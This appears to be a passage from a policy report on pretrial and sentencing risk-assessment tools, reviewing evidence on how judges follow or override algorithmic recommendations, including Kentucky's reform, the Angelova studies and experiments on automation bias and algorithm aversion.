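Lenient bail does not increase pretrial release if the defendant would have been released anyway. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used more than a million criminal cases to measure the overall effect of making risk assessment mandatory in Kentucky. The reform changed bail setting significantly but increased pretrial release only slightly, and it had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends.

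Stevenson and Doleac found that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendation in every case.

Two things explain why 4 points is so much less than 37. First, judges often rejected the recommendation. The median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, though some judges did so for more than 70% and others almost never did. Second, many of the people who benefited would have paid their bail and gone home anyway. If 15 people in every 100 get lenient bail because of the reform, and 11 of them could have raised the money, the reform frees only 4 more people, although it spares the other 11 a payment. These figures come from studies with different samples, so they match only approximately.

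Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial rose along with releases. The additional people released may account for some of this increase. People who would have been released anyway no longer had money at stake, which may have given them less reason to come to court. This second explanation is uncertain, because the final report on the Dane County trial suggested that cash bail had little effect on behaviour.

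### Why the effect faded

The change in Kentucky did not last. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the magazine. Stevenson and Doleac report that the overall release rate had fallen below its pre-reform level within a couple of years.

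Albright's data end in June 2013, so her estimate is an average for roughly the first two years. It is evidence on whether recommendations can change decisions, but a legislature should not rely on it to predict their effect in year five.

Researchers have not established why the effect faded, but the blame theory offers one possible explanation. A recommendation protects a judge from blame only while the public accepts it as an excuse, and one notorious crime could end that acceptance. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, a result Albright also thinks could reflect fear of blame. Over several years, most judges will see such a case in the news.

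Experience could also push judges back towards money bail. They usually hear only about their false negatives, and the reform produced more of those. A judge who learned only from these visible mistakes would drift back even if the recommendation were sound.

Two more ordinary possible explanations don't require any judge to have changed her mind about the tool. Judges who heard the reasons for the reform in 2011 may have retired, and their successors may have treated the recommendation as just another item in a phone call. Judges may also have found it a burden at first to give a reason for an override, then got used to it after a few hundred calls.

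Some of the apparent fading may have had causes other than a change in how judges responded to the 2011 recommendations. Kentucky replaced its formula with the PSA in July 2013, so later figures come from judges who were using a different tool. The mix of arrests may also have changed. How long an effect lasts is harder to measure than the initial effect, because a decline spread over four years has many more possible causes than a jump in the month of a reform. The assumption that two groups of cases would otherwise have moved in parallel also becomes less believable with each year.

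A state could check whether its recommendations still influence judges by tracking the gap in release rates between people just below and just above its cut-off each year. If the gap shrinks while the formula stays the same, the recommendation is losing its influence. If the gap holds while release rates fall for everybody, judges are becoming stricter for some other reason. Comparing the same judges over time would show whether turnover is responsible.

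Kentucky does not seem to be unique, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a sentencing tool in Virginia also lost influence over the years. They take this as evidence against the common fear that officials will defer to algorithms more as they get used to them. Two American states are a small sample, though, and in both the advice was more lenient than judges were inclined to be. Advice to be more severe might keep its influence longer, because a judge who follows it runs little risk of a visible mistake.

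Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk assessment tool. They note that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges and that two successive governors championed the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges must win elections. The comparison fits the blame theory well. But New Jersey adopted the tool as part of a comprehensive package of reforms, so the fall in its jail population does not measure the tool's effect.

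### Evidence from other places

Most evaluations measure the combined effect of a tool's scores, recommendations and cut-offs. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers studied how risk scores affected judges and defendants in Travis County, Texas. Albright places their work among studies that compare officials who have no algorithm with officials who have one and may disregard it. Such comparisons are useful to a county deciding whether to adopt a tool exactly as another county runs it, but less useful to one that wants to keep the scores and drop the recommendations, or to change the cut-off.

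Richard Berk's 2017 study of parole in Pennsylvania assesses how forecasts from the random forest mentioned at the start of this report affected the parole board's decisions and reoffending. The study evaluates a working parole board, so it belongs with the Travis County study, although Albright groups it with research that compares people with an algorithm acting alone, such as the New York bail simulation. Parole decisions differ so much from bail decisions that even a clear result about one would be a poor guide to the other.

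Pooling many studies might make the results depend less on the peculiarities of each place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 observational studies of risk assessment tools. It found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an *odds ratio* here is the odds with the tool divided by the odds without it. If a court incarcerated 40% of people without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that to about 30%. If 30% reoffended, an odds ratio of 0.85 would lower that to about 27%.

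The review calls these reductions small, but jailing 30% of people instead of 40% would be a noticeable change for a court. A greater problem is that the tools may not have caused the reductions. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Averaging does not remove a bias that many studies share. Places tend to adopt a tool together with other reforms, and a before-and-after study includes the effects of those reforms in its estimate of the tool's effect.

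Studies with better designs have had less encouraging results. The Dane County trial found no significant change in new arrests or days in jail, and in Kentucky the small rise in releases came with more missed hearings and more crime. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. "Modest" is a fair description of the change in how many people went free in Kentucky, but it is too weak for the change in the type of bail that judges there set in the first two years.

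## Good and bad overrides

An override is good if it replaces an error with a correct decision, and bad if it does the opposite. Suppose a county's grid recommends cash bail for Cole, the invented defendant who missed one hearing, and three judges each order a signature bond instead. The court file shows the same override each time, but the judges have different reasons. The first has learned that Cole missed the hearing because he was in hospital, which is information the tool lacks. The second accepts the score but thinks that jailing a 22-year-old over a theft is worse than a missed court date, so he weighs the errors differently. The third likes Cole's confident manner and thinks it means he will come back. If a confident manner predicts nothing, she has misjudged the case.

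The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of useful extra knowledge in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. A sensible person who learns that the professor has just broken his leg would ignore the formula, even if it predicts well on ordinary evenings. Few people in the past data had a broken leg, so the formula has no term for it.

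Meehl thought people should overrule a formula very rarely, because few facts are as decisive as a broken leg. Cole's hospital stay is less decisive, since it explains only one missed hearing. Without that missed hearing, his FTA score would fall from 4 to 3. A judge who treats the hospital stay as proof that Cole will attend every future hearing gives a relevant fact too much weight.

### Telling the reasons apart

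One case rarely reveals why an official departed from the advice, but many cases together can show a pattern.

| Reason for overriding | Where the overrides fall | How the people concerned behave |
|---|---|---|
| Knows something the tool does not | Anywhere on the scale, wherever the extra fact turns up | People released against the advice do better than their scores predict |
| Weighs errors differently | Mostly in one direction and near the cut-off | About as their scores predict |
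| Misjudges the case | Anywhere on the scale | No better than their scores predict, or worse |

Researchers can also see how judges weigh errors when the consequences of an error change but the defendants stay the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Judges learn nothing about a defendant from the election calendar, so some of their overrides at other times probably came from how they weighed the errors. The result also supports the idea, raised by the Kentucky reform, that judges respond to the blame they expect.

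The last column of the table is harder to fill in because, when a judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing, researchers can't observe how that person would have behaved if released. This is called the selective labels problem.

### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues designed a method that deals with both the hidden outcomes and the differences in strictness. They define misconduct as a missed hearing or a new arrest before the case ends. The example of an invented judge, Mora, shows how the method works.

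1. Take the judge's release rate and the misconduct among the people she released. Mora releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 126 of them (18%) commit misconduct.
2. Find the score cut-off that would release the same share. If 70% of defendants have 12 points or fewer, a cut-off of 12 also releases 700 people. This may differ from the cut-off behind the official recommendation.
3. Estimate how many of those 700 low scorers would commit misconduct if all of them went free. Mora released only 560 of them, so 140 outcomes are missing. But her colleagues receive cases more or less at random, see the same mix of people, and in some courtrooms release nearly all the low scorers.
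4. Subtract the tool's estimated misconduct rate from the judge's actual one.

Step 3 depends on a line drawn through the judges' results:

| Judge | Share of low scorers released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Mora | 80% | 15.0% |
| Novak | 90% | 15.5% |
| Osei | 96% | 15.8% |
| **Line extended to full release** | **100%** | **16.0%** |

The tool's rate is therefore 16%, or 112 people out of 700. Mora's rate is two percentage points higher, which means 14 more people commit misconduct.

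Because Mora and the tool each detain 300 people, her 14 extra false negatives come with 14 extra false positives. She makes more errors of both kinds, so the tool is better however much weight someone gives to a needless detention. If she had differed from the tool only in strictness, she would have released people in order of their scores up to her own cut-off, and the difference would have been zero.

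The method evaluates a judge's decisions as a whole, so some of Mora's overrides may have been excellent. It also compares the tool alone with a judge who has seen its advice, so it does not show whether Mora would have decided better or worse without the advice.

### Results for 62 judges

Angelova and colleagues applied the method to 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool gave scores from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for everyone with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. The tool still influenced their decisions, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

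In a 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues report that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool in both accuracy and fairness.

The 2022 draft and the 2023 working paper both report that misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. Both also report that, for nearly 70% of the judges, misconduct among the defendants they released was higher than if they had released the same number of people by lottery.

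Of the people whom judges released against a recommendation to detain, 29% committed misconduct, compared with 14% of those released in line with the advice. This difference helps to explain the loss. If a judge releases 100 high scorers against the advice and detains 100 typical low scorers to keep her release rate the same, she adds about 15 cases of misconduct. She may still believe that her overrides were right, because the high scorers she releases will usually behave well.

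The differences between judges tended to persist, so they were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate, based on the earlier half, was one point above the tool's was on average 0.69 points above it in the later half.

Judges' override rates did not predict their performance, so a court could not have found its better judges by counting overrides. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict performance either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the other characteristics. Hiring may be different. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode the advice made worse hires.

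### What the better judges do differently

To look for reasons, Angelova and colleagues put judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool in a "low-skill" group and everyone else in a "high-skill" group. The high-skill group handled about a fifth of the cases. It must include some judges whose performance is unclear from the data, so comparisons between the groups probably understate how much the best judges differ from the rest.

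Both groups used the tool's inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained one model per group to imitate its decisions from those inputs alone, and the two models had nearly identical misconduct rates. The high-skill judges did better than their model, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came from something outside the tool's inputs, which economists call *private information*.

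Two details on the printed report that judges received, an out-of-state address and a missing telephone number, did little to predict misconduct, but low-skill judges reacted to them more strongly than high-skill judges did. Low-skill judges were 9.1 percentage points less likely to release people with an out-of-state address than similar people without one, while for high-skill judges the difference was 3.3 points. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the high-skill judges gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and money.

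These facts leave most of the gap unexplained. Low-skill judges had misconduct rates 3.5 points above the tool's, and only about 1 point of that was predictable from the tool's inputs and the facts the researchers coded from the report. The rest is puzzling because judges in this court usually decided before the hearing, so they had little information beyond the report. The hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. Perhaps the better judges read the descriptions of the charges more carefully, or combined facts in ways that the researchers' model missed.

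High-skill judges may also have been better at setting release conditions, apart from any skill at prediction. At the same risk score, they were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges were 9.9 points more likely to set money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have a lower misconduct rate even if she releases the same people as her colleagues. The method would count this as skill in choosing whom to release.

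The researchers also tested how judges reacted to a shocking event that was irrelevant to their later cases. The event was hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had ordered the earlier release. Over the next four shifts, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, returning to normal by the fourth. The rate fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and showed no clear change among high-skill judges. Most of the additional detentions involved people whom the tool recommended releasing.

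Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid memory, which would be a form of misjudgement. They point out that misconduct among released people did not detectably change. But their estimates imply that detaining another 5 in every 100 people, strictly in order of risk score, would lower the misconduct rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, far less than this test could detect. The quick return to normal is better evidence that the judges had learned nothing lasting about risk. But fear of blame, the explanation Albright suggests, would account for it equally well.

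### Are the judges' goals and the line right?

The method can identify mistakes only if judges are trying to prevent misconduct. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only that goal, but it did not specify how to weigh a missed hearing against a violent crime. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using different outcome measures.

| Outcome counted | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than a lottery |
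|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing or new arrest | 90% | 69% |
| Missed hearing only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrest only | 94% | 92% |
| Estimated social cost of the misconduct | 91% | 80% |

On every outcome, most judges did worse than the tool, so a special concern about violence cannot explain the result. This evidence is broader than that in Rambachan's study of New York judges, which, as Courthouse News points out, measured only whether released people came to court. At least 74% of judges also did worse in separate analyses by race, age, education and seriousness of charge.

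Goals that the data do not record could still matter. A judge may know that a father is a high risk but release him because his children would otherwise go into care. Angelova and colleagues accept that such a judge would fall short of her legal mandate without making a prediction error.

Money bail also makes overrides harder to interpret. The study counts people as released if they paid their bail and as detained if they did not. Among those released despite a recommendation to detain, 82% had paid money bail, so their release depended partly on whether someone could find the money. Likewise, some people counted as detained against the advice may have had a judge who expected them to pay. In those cases, the judge misjudged what they could afford rather than how they would behave if released. Low-skill judges did especially badly when they set money bail, which suggests that such errors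 contribute to the result.

The other main assumption concerns the line through the judges' results. Without any assumption about the missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But many judges release nearly all low scorers, so the line doesn't have to extend far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst and then the best about the outcomes still missing, the share was between 87% and 90%. Using a flexible curve instead of a straight line gave 98%.

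The comparison with a lottery is much less secure because it depends on an estimate of the misconduct rate if the court released everybody. That estimate is 14.7%, while the rate among people the judges actually released was 15.9%. If both figures are right, the 17% of people who were detained would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%, so judges were detaining safer people than they released. But the margin of error on the 14.7% allows any rate for the detained from zero to about 20%, and at the top of that range the average judge would beat a lottery. The share of judges who did worse than a lottery also falls to 41% if the researchers leave out their adjustment for when each judge worked. The adjustment is sensible because cases are assigned to judges at random only within a shift, but the result should be treated with caution because it changes so much without the adjustment.

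### Why the Dane County judge did better than the tool

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool's recommendations every time would have produced more errors than the judge made. This finding and the mid-Atlantic study's can both be true because the two studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations as they stood, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's cut-off until it was exactly as strict as each judge.

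Both results can be true of the same judge and the same tool. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people would offend if released without restriction:

| Who decides | People restricted | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 250 | 180 | 130 | 310 |
| The tool, as its designers set it | 360 | 250 | 90 | 340 |
| The tool, with its cut-off moved | 250 | 165 | 115 | 280 |

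The judge makes fewer errors than the tool's official recommendations do, but more than the tool would if it were as strict as she is. In this court, the tool ranks people better than she does, but its designers chose a cut-off that is too harsh if the two kinds of error count equally.

Someone may not count the two kinds of error equally. The harsher tool makes 70 more false positives than the judge and 40 fewer false negatives, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a needless restriction is less than 0.57 (40/70) times as bad as a harmful release. With the cut-off moved, the tool makes 15 fewer errors of each kind than the judge, so it is better however the errors are weighted.

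This example shows that the findings are compatible, but a harsh cut-off may not be the whole reason in Dane County. The trial's final report suggested that the PSA ranked people poorly there, in which case a better cut-off would not have helped much. Researchers could check this using Ben-Michael and colleagues' method, which can compare the judge with any rule based on the recorded facts, even one that no court has tried. They could raise the framework's cut-off until it recommended cash bail as often as the judge imposed it, then see whether the framework still made more errors than the judge.

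The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from data on its own defendants and updated it several times, whereas Dane County used a national formula and attached a local framework to it. A machine-learning model trained on the same facts as the city's tool lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points.

The judges also worked with different information. The Dane County commissioner had the lawyers' accounts and a police affidavit, any of which could reveal a fact that the algorithm hadn't taken into account and that would change the prediction. A judge in the mid-Atlantic city mostly had the printed report.

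The studies even differ on what counts as a restriction. A defendant who is given cash bail and pays it the same afternoon counts as restricted in the Dane County analysis but as released in the other. A judge could be good at deciding who needs a financial incentive but bad at predicting who will end up in jail.

Finally, one man made nearly all the decisions in the Dane County trial. If about one judge in ten can outperform a good tool, it is not very surprising that he outperformed a mediocre one with a harsh cut-off.

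### Overrides by staff, and scores that are wrong

In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial services officers could also override the tool by recommending, with a supervisor's approval, that the judge depart from its advice. Angelova and colleagues report that the officers did so in about 8% of cases and nearly always asked for detention. Judges were more than 20 percentage points less likely to release someone with such a recommendation than a similar person without one. The study does not measure whether the officers were right.

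Probation and prison staff also tend to override towards caution. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) found that when American federal probation officers overrode a risk level, they almost always raised it. People's reoffending matched the original level better than the officers' level. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) found that staff adjustments in Quebec also made risk levels less accurate.

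These results are evidence against the idea that staff usually have information the formula leaves out, but they do not rule out the other two reasons. An officer may agree that a man convicted of a sexual offence is unlikely to reoffend and still want him closely supervised, because another offence would cause grave harm. Close supervision can also make a sound override look mistaken. If an officer correctly identifies a dangerous person and the additional supervision prevents an offence, the records will show no offence, and the person will appear to have been low risk. Comparing officers who receive similar cases but override at different rates would help to separate these possibilities.

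The evidence is more favourable to officials when the score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who used a risk score to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. Some of the scores had been miscalculated. According to Angelova and colleagues, the main finding was that workers were more likely to override a recommendation when the score behind it was incorrect. The details of a call may plainly contradict a faulty score, which gives an official an advantage she lacks when the tool works properly. The same workers could therefore be good at catching faulty scores but poor at improving on sound ones.

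Workers who are more likely to override incorrect scores may still miss many of them, and most of their overrides may be of correct scores. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scores are faulty, and that workers override 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the others. They catch 30 faulty scores and miss 20. They also override 190 correctly calculated scores, which make up 86% of their overrides. Whether those 190 overrides help or harm children depends on how well the workers judge ordinary cases. Angelova and colleagues note that the hotline study could not measure how overrides affected the accuracy of decisions. An agency could rely less on workers' vigilance by checking the calculation automatically, which would catch faults without encouraging staff to second-guess correct scores.

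## Over-reliance, aversion and selective use

A hotline worker who overrides faulty scores more often than sound ones is using the tool as its designers hope. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*, which Raees and Papangelis, following earlier work, define as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Officials fall short of this standard when they follow bad advice or reject good advice.

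| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | Correct reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Not followed** | Under-reliance | Correct override |

Three other terms describe the habits behind the results in the table. *Automation bias* means giving automated advice more weight than it deserves, including when other evidence contradicts it, and leads to over-reliance. *Algorithm aversion* means giving advice less weight than its record deserves, and leads to under-reliance. *Selective adherence* means following advice mainly when it fits what the official already believed, and can lead to either error.

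A single bad decision does not show that an official habitually over-relies on algorithmic advice or rejects it. If a tool is right 80% of the time and an official has no other information, his best policy is to follow it every time, even though one decision in five will count as over-reliance. He shows automation bias only if he had good reason to doubt the advice in some of those cases and followed it anyway. Likewise, a judge who rejects sound advice because a witness lied to her has made an error, but not out of aversion to algorithms.

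### One official with all three habits

Imrie, a hypothetical custody sergeant, receives 300 recommendations from a tool on whether to release or detain, 100 in each of three kinds of case. The tool is right 80% of the time in each kind.

- **Fraud.** Imrie finds these cases confusing and accepts the advice without opening the file. In the 20 cases where the tool is wrong, a document in the file plainly contradicts it.
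- **Domestic violence.** She thinks the tool is worthless here and rejects half of its advice, good and bad alike.
- **Theft.** She forms a quick impression, accepts the advice if it matches and rejects it if it doesn't.

| | Followed, right | Followed, wrong | Rejected, right | Rejected, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Domestic violence | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Theft | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
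| **Total** | **168** | **42** | **72** | **18** |

Imrie shows automation bias in fraud cases, aversion in domestic violence cases and selective adherence in theft cases. She overrides 90 of 300 recommendations (30%) and decides 186 cases correctly. A colleague who also overrides 90, including all 60 that are wrong, decides 270 correctly. Their override rates are the same, so no one can tell from the rate alone which of them has a problem or what the problem is.

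In the theft cases, Imrie would have made the same decisions without the tool. She could truthfully say that she follows its advice in most of them, but selective adherence taken to its limit leaves the advice with no influence. The habit affects people only when it is partial, so that the advice changes her mind about some suspects and not others.

Experimenters can measure these habits better if they record each person's decision before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use only the cases where this first decision and the advice differ. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who start out right keep their decision when the advice is incorrect. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows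 it scores the reverse. To score highly on both, a person has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

Courts can rarely calculate either figure. They don't record a first decision, and because of the selective labels problem, they don't know the right answer for many of the people they detain. Most direct evidence on the three habits therefore comes from experiments in which the researcher knows the answer.

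### Experiments on reliance

The experiment closest to bail is *Human Decision Making with Machine Advice* (2019), by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi. They gave lay participants descriptions of real defendants and asked them to predict reoffending. Participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing the algorithm's. They were less dismissive of the advice than this figure suggests, because they had no reason to switch when it already matched their answer. If participants had initially agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases, they would have switched in almost a quarter of the disagreements.

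In further rounds, participants either learned after each case whether the advice had been right or earned money for accurate predictions. Neither change made them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. This fits the evidence from Kentucky, where a recommendation seemed to influence judges' decisions by changing what they stood to lose rather than what they believed.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants. The decisions concerned teachers' jobs rather than crime. To test for automation bias, they told some participants that a prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants gave the algorithm's prediction no more weight than the expert's in any of the three experiments.

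This is good evidence that civil servants do not trust a prediction more because it is called algorithmic. It is weaker evidence against over-reliance, since people who trusted bad predictions from either source, such as a judge who accepts whatever a probation officer or a computer writes, would produce the same result.

Participants in the second experiment showed selective adherence, following advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert. If so, the result may not hold for civil servants at other times.

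In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch police officers on a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether the recommendation agreed with officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuition, and the explanations did not affect their trust.

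The researchers conclude that the officers do not follow such systems blindly. But officers who always behaved this way would be in Imrie's position with her theft cases. They would reject faulty advice that surprised them, but also sound advice that could have corrected a mistake. They might also become more confident when the system's advice matched their own opinion.

Advice can also change a decision even when nobody follows it. Government Technology's *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions* reports an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw risk scores gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing. A judge who did this might detain more people at every level of risk, including some the tool rates as safe. The four-cell table would record those detentions as rejected advice, even though the tool caused them.

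### What the laboratory leaves out

Nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and about a third used a simulated system rather than a working one. Testing novices could overstate over-reliance in court, because people without expertise in a task tend to rely more on advice, especially when the task is hard. A bail judge with 15 years' experience has seen thousands of defendants, and so has some basis for disagreeing with the advice.

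Written vignettes may instead understate over-reliance. They present a few relevant facts in a fixed order, with time to read them and no interruptions from lawyers. Participants do not worry about press coverage or a supervisor, and their decisions send nobody to jail. Yet officials may be most tempted to accept a score without checking it when they are overloaded. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that one judge, called Brown, found the score most useful on days when he had just run into court and had no time to go through the file. On other days, he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it. An experiment that gives everyone enough time will miss how Brown uses the score when he is rushed.

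### Eight judges think aloud

For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight working judges from two American states. The judges had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench, and all came from districts that used the PSA. In hour-long video calls, each judge read reports on invented defendants, based on real cases from Iowa, and described their reasoning as they decided. The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases each.

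The researchers wanted to know whether it would help to provide a *counterfactual explanation*, which lists small changes to the inputs that would alter a model's output. For example, if Cole, the defendant invented earlier, were 23 instead of 22, his score for new criminal arrest would be 4 instead of 5. The judge is supposed to learn from this that the score depends heavily on one year of age, and then decide how far to trust it.

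The judges decided each case before seeing the explanation, and could then change their decision. At first they mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. One judge saw a version with one missed hearing instead of two and thought the record had been corrected. When shown a hypothetical pending charge, the same judge wanted to know what the charge was. When an explanation listed changes in both directions, several judges were unsure which set applied to the defendant.

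Once the judges understood the explanations, they set them aside, because the defendant in front of them was the same person as before. Better training made little difference. After the first four judges misread the explanations, the researchers gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the idea back, but they still misread the explanations when they reached the cases.

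Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, not what would follow if the defendant were a different person with a different past. One judge did see the point, saying that if one small change moved the recommendation by several steps, it would raise doubts about "the underlying math".

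A sample of eight judges who saw about four cases each is too small to show that explanations never change decisions. An unchanged decision is also not necessarily a mistake, since the judge may have had good reasons that did not depend on the score. The misreading is more worrying, because a judge who mistakes a hypothetical conviction for a real one could jail somebody as a result.

The judges' running commentary also showed how one person can combine several habits. One said he relied mostly on the facts of the case, then explained that he accepted the recommendation when the score was very high or very low and looked at the individual factors when it was in the middle. Another also put the facts first, but adopted the recommendation for consistency when it was close to the judge's own view. A third never looked at the recommendations in court and considered the PSA invalid for domestic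 violence.

A fourth judge followed recommendations that seemed too demanding because trainers had asked judges to comply while researchers were assessing the tool. Court records would show agreement in those cases, which an analyst might mistake for trust. Worse, the request could distort the evaluation it was meant to help, because judges may behave differently once nobody is asking them to comply.

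### A tool that judges did not know they had

Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020. It adds up points for factors such as age and prior convictions, but the judge never sees the total. For people at low or high risk, a small box on the sentencing form displays "Additional Information", suggesting that the judge order a background report. For everyone else, it displays "NA". The state's sentencing commission had removed the scores and charts from the form after years of public criticism.

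Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and commission staff. Her abstract reports 23 interviewees, but the groups in her methods description add up to 22. Only two judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it changing a decision to order a report. Several judges asked her to show them where it was on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

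Judges who had heard of the tool mostly considered it useless. They already had habits for when to order a report, and in the two largest counties the reports contained little that they could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or longer. For a low-risk person awaiting a short sentence in jail, following the advice might mean more time behind bars, contrary to the tool's purpose.

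Pruss calls this algorithm aversion and argues that it comes from the organisation rather than from distrust of machines. Her account of the causes is convincing, but the label is too broad. A judge who doesn't know that advice exists has not given it too little weight, and one who thinks that a report would only delay a release may have judged the advice correctly. More than half of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the process. One, a self-described "cheerleader" for such tools, preferred the more detailed one that the county's probation department already used.

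Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and she openly opposes these technologies. But judges interested in the tool were probably more willing to talk about it, which would make the sample too favourable to it. The sentencing commission, which had no reason to want this result, also found no matching change in how often judges ordered reports.

### Scores as justification

Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban counties and watched 50 hours of proceedings in one of them. Judges could hardly overlook the scores, because pretrial officers presented them at the hearing, but the judges used them selectively, and often to defend a decision against critics.

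Hearings usually opened with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. Judges cited a score when it supported their decision, and otherwise said they were ruling "despite" it and gave another reason. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted to using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". Esthappan emphasises the use of scores to justify harsh measures, but Hall's example is of using one to justify leniency towards a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up.

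Another judge, Garcia, dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack because the score rested on a long criminal history. She also distrusted low scores in cases involving high-capacity gun magazines, which the tool did not consider. Months later, Esthappan watched her decide six cases in half an hour from a standard script. In the seventh, which involved such a magazine, she interrupted the public defender and ordered detention despite a low score. Her behaviour in court matched her own account of it, which gives some support to the interview evidence.

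Garcia may have been misjudging the risk, since the New York simulation suggested that judges give the current charge too much weight. She may also have been considering the harm that such a weapon could do, which the probability of a new arrest does not measure.

When a judge uses a score to justify a decision, the score may have changed the decision or only how the judge explained it. The score had no influence if Hall would have released the defendant anyway, but it was decisive if he would otherwise have given in to the victim, even though it taught him nothing about the defendant. Interviews can show that judges use scores this way, but even Hall may not know how often he would have decided differently without them.

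### What judges say and what records show

Virginia offers a rare chance to compare what judges say about a risk tool with how they sentence. The state's sentencing tool identifies low-risk drug and property offenders and recommends an alternative to the prison or jail term in the guidelines. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) surveyed Virginia's 161 circuit judges and compared the 85 replies with a year of sentencing records.

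About half of the judges who replied said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and about a third said they usually did. In the records, 42% of low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence. That share ranged from 7% to 85% among individual judges.

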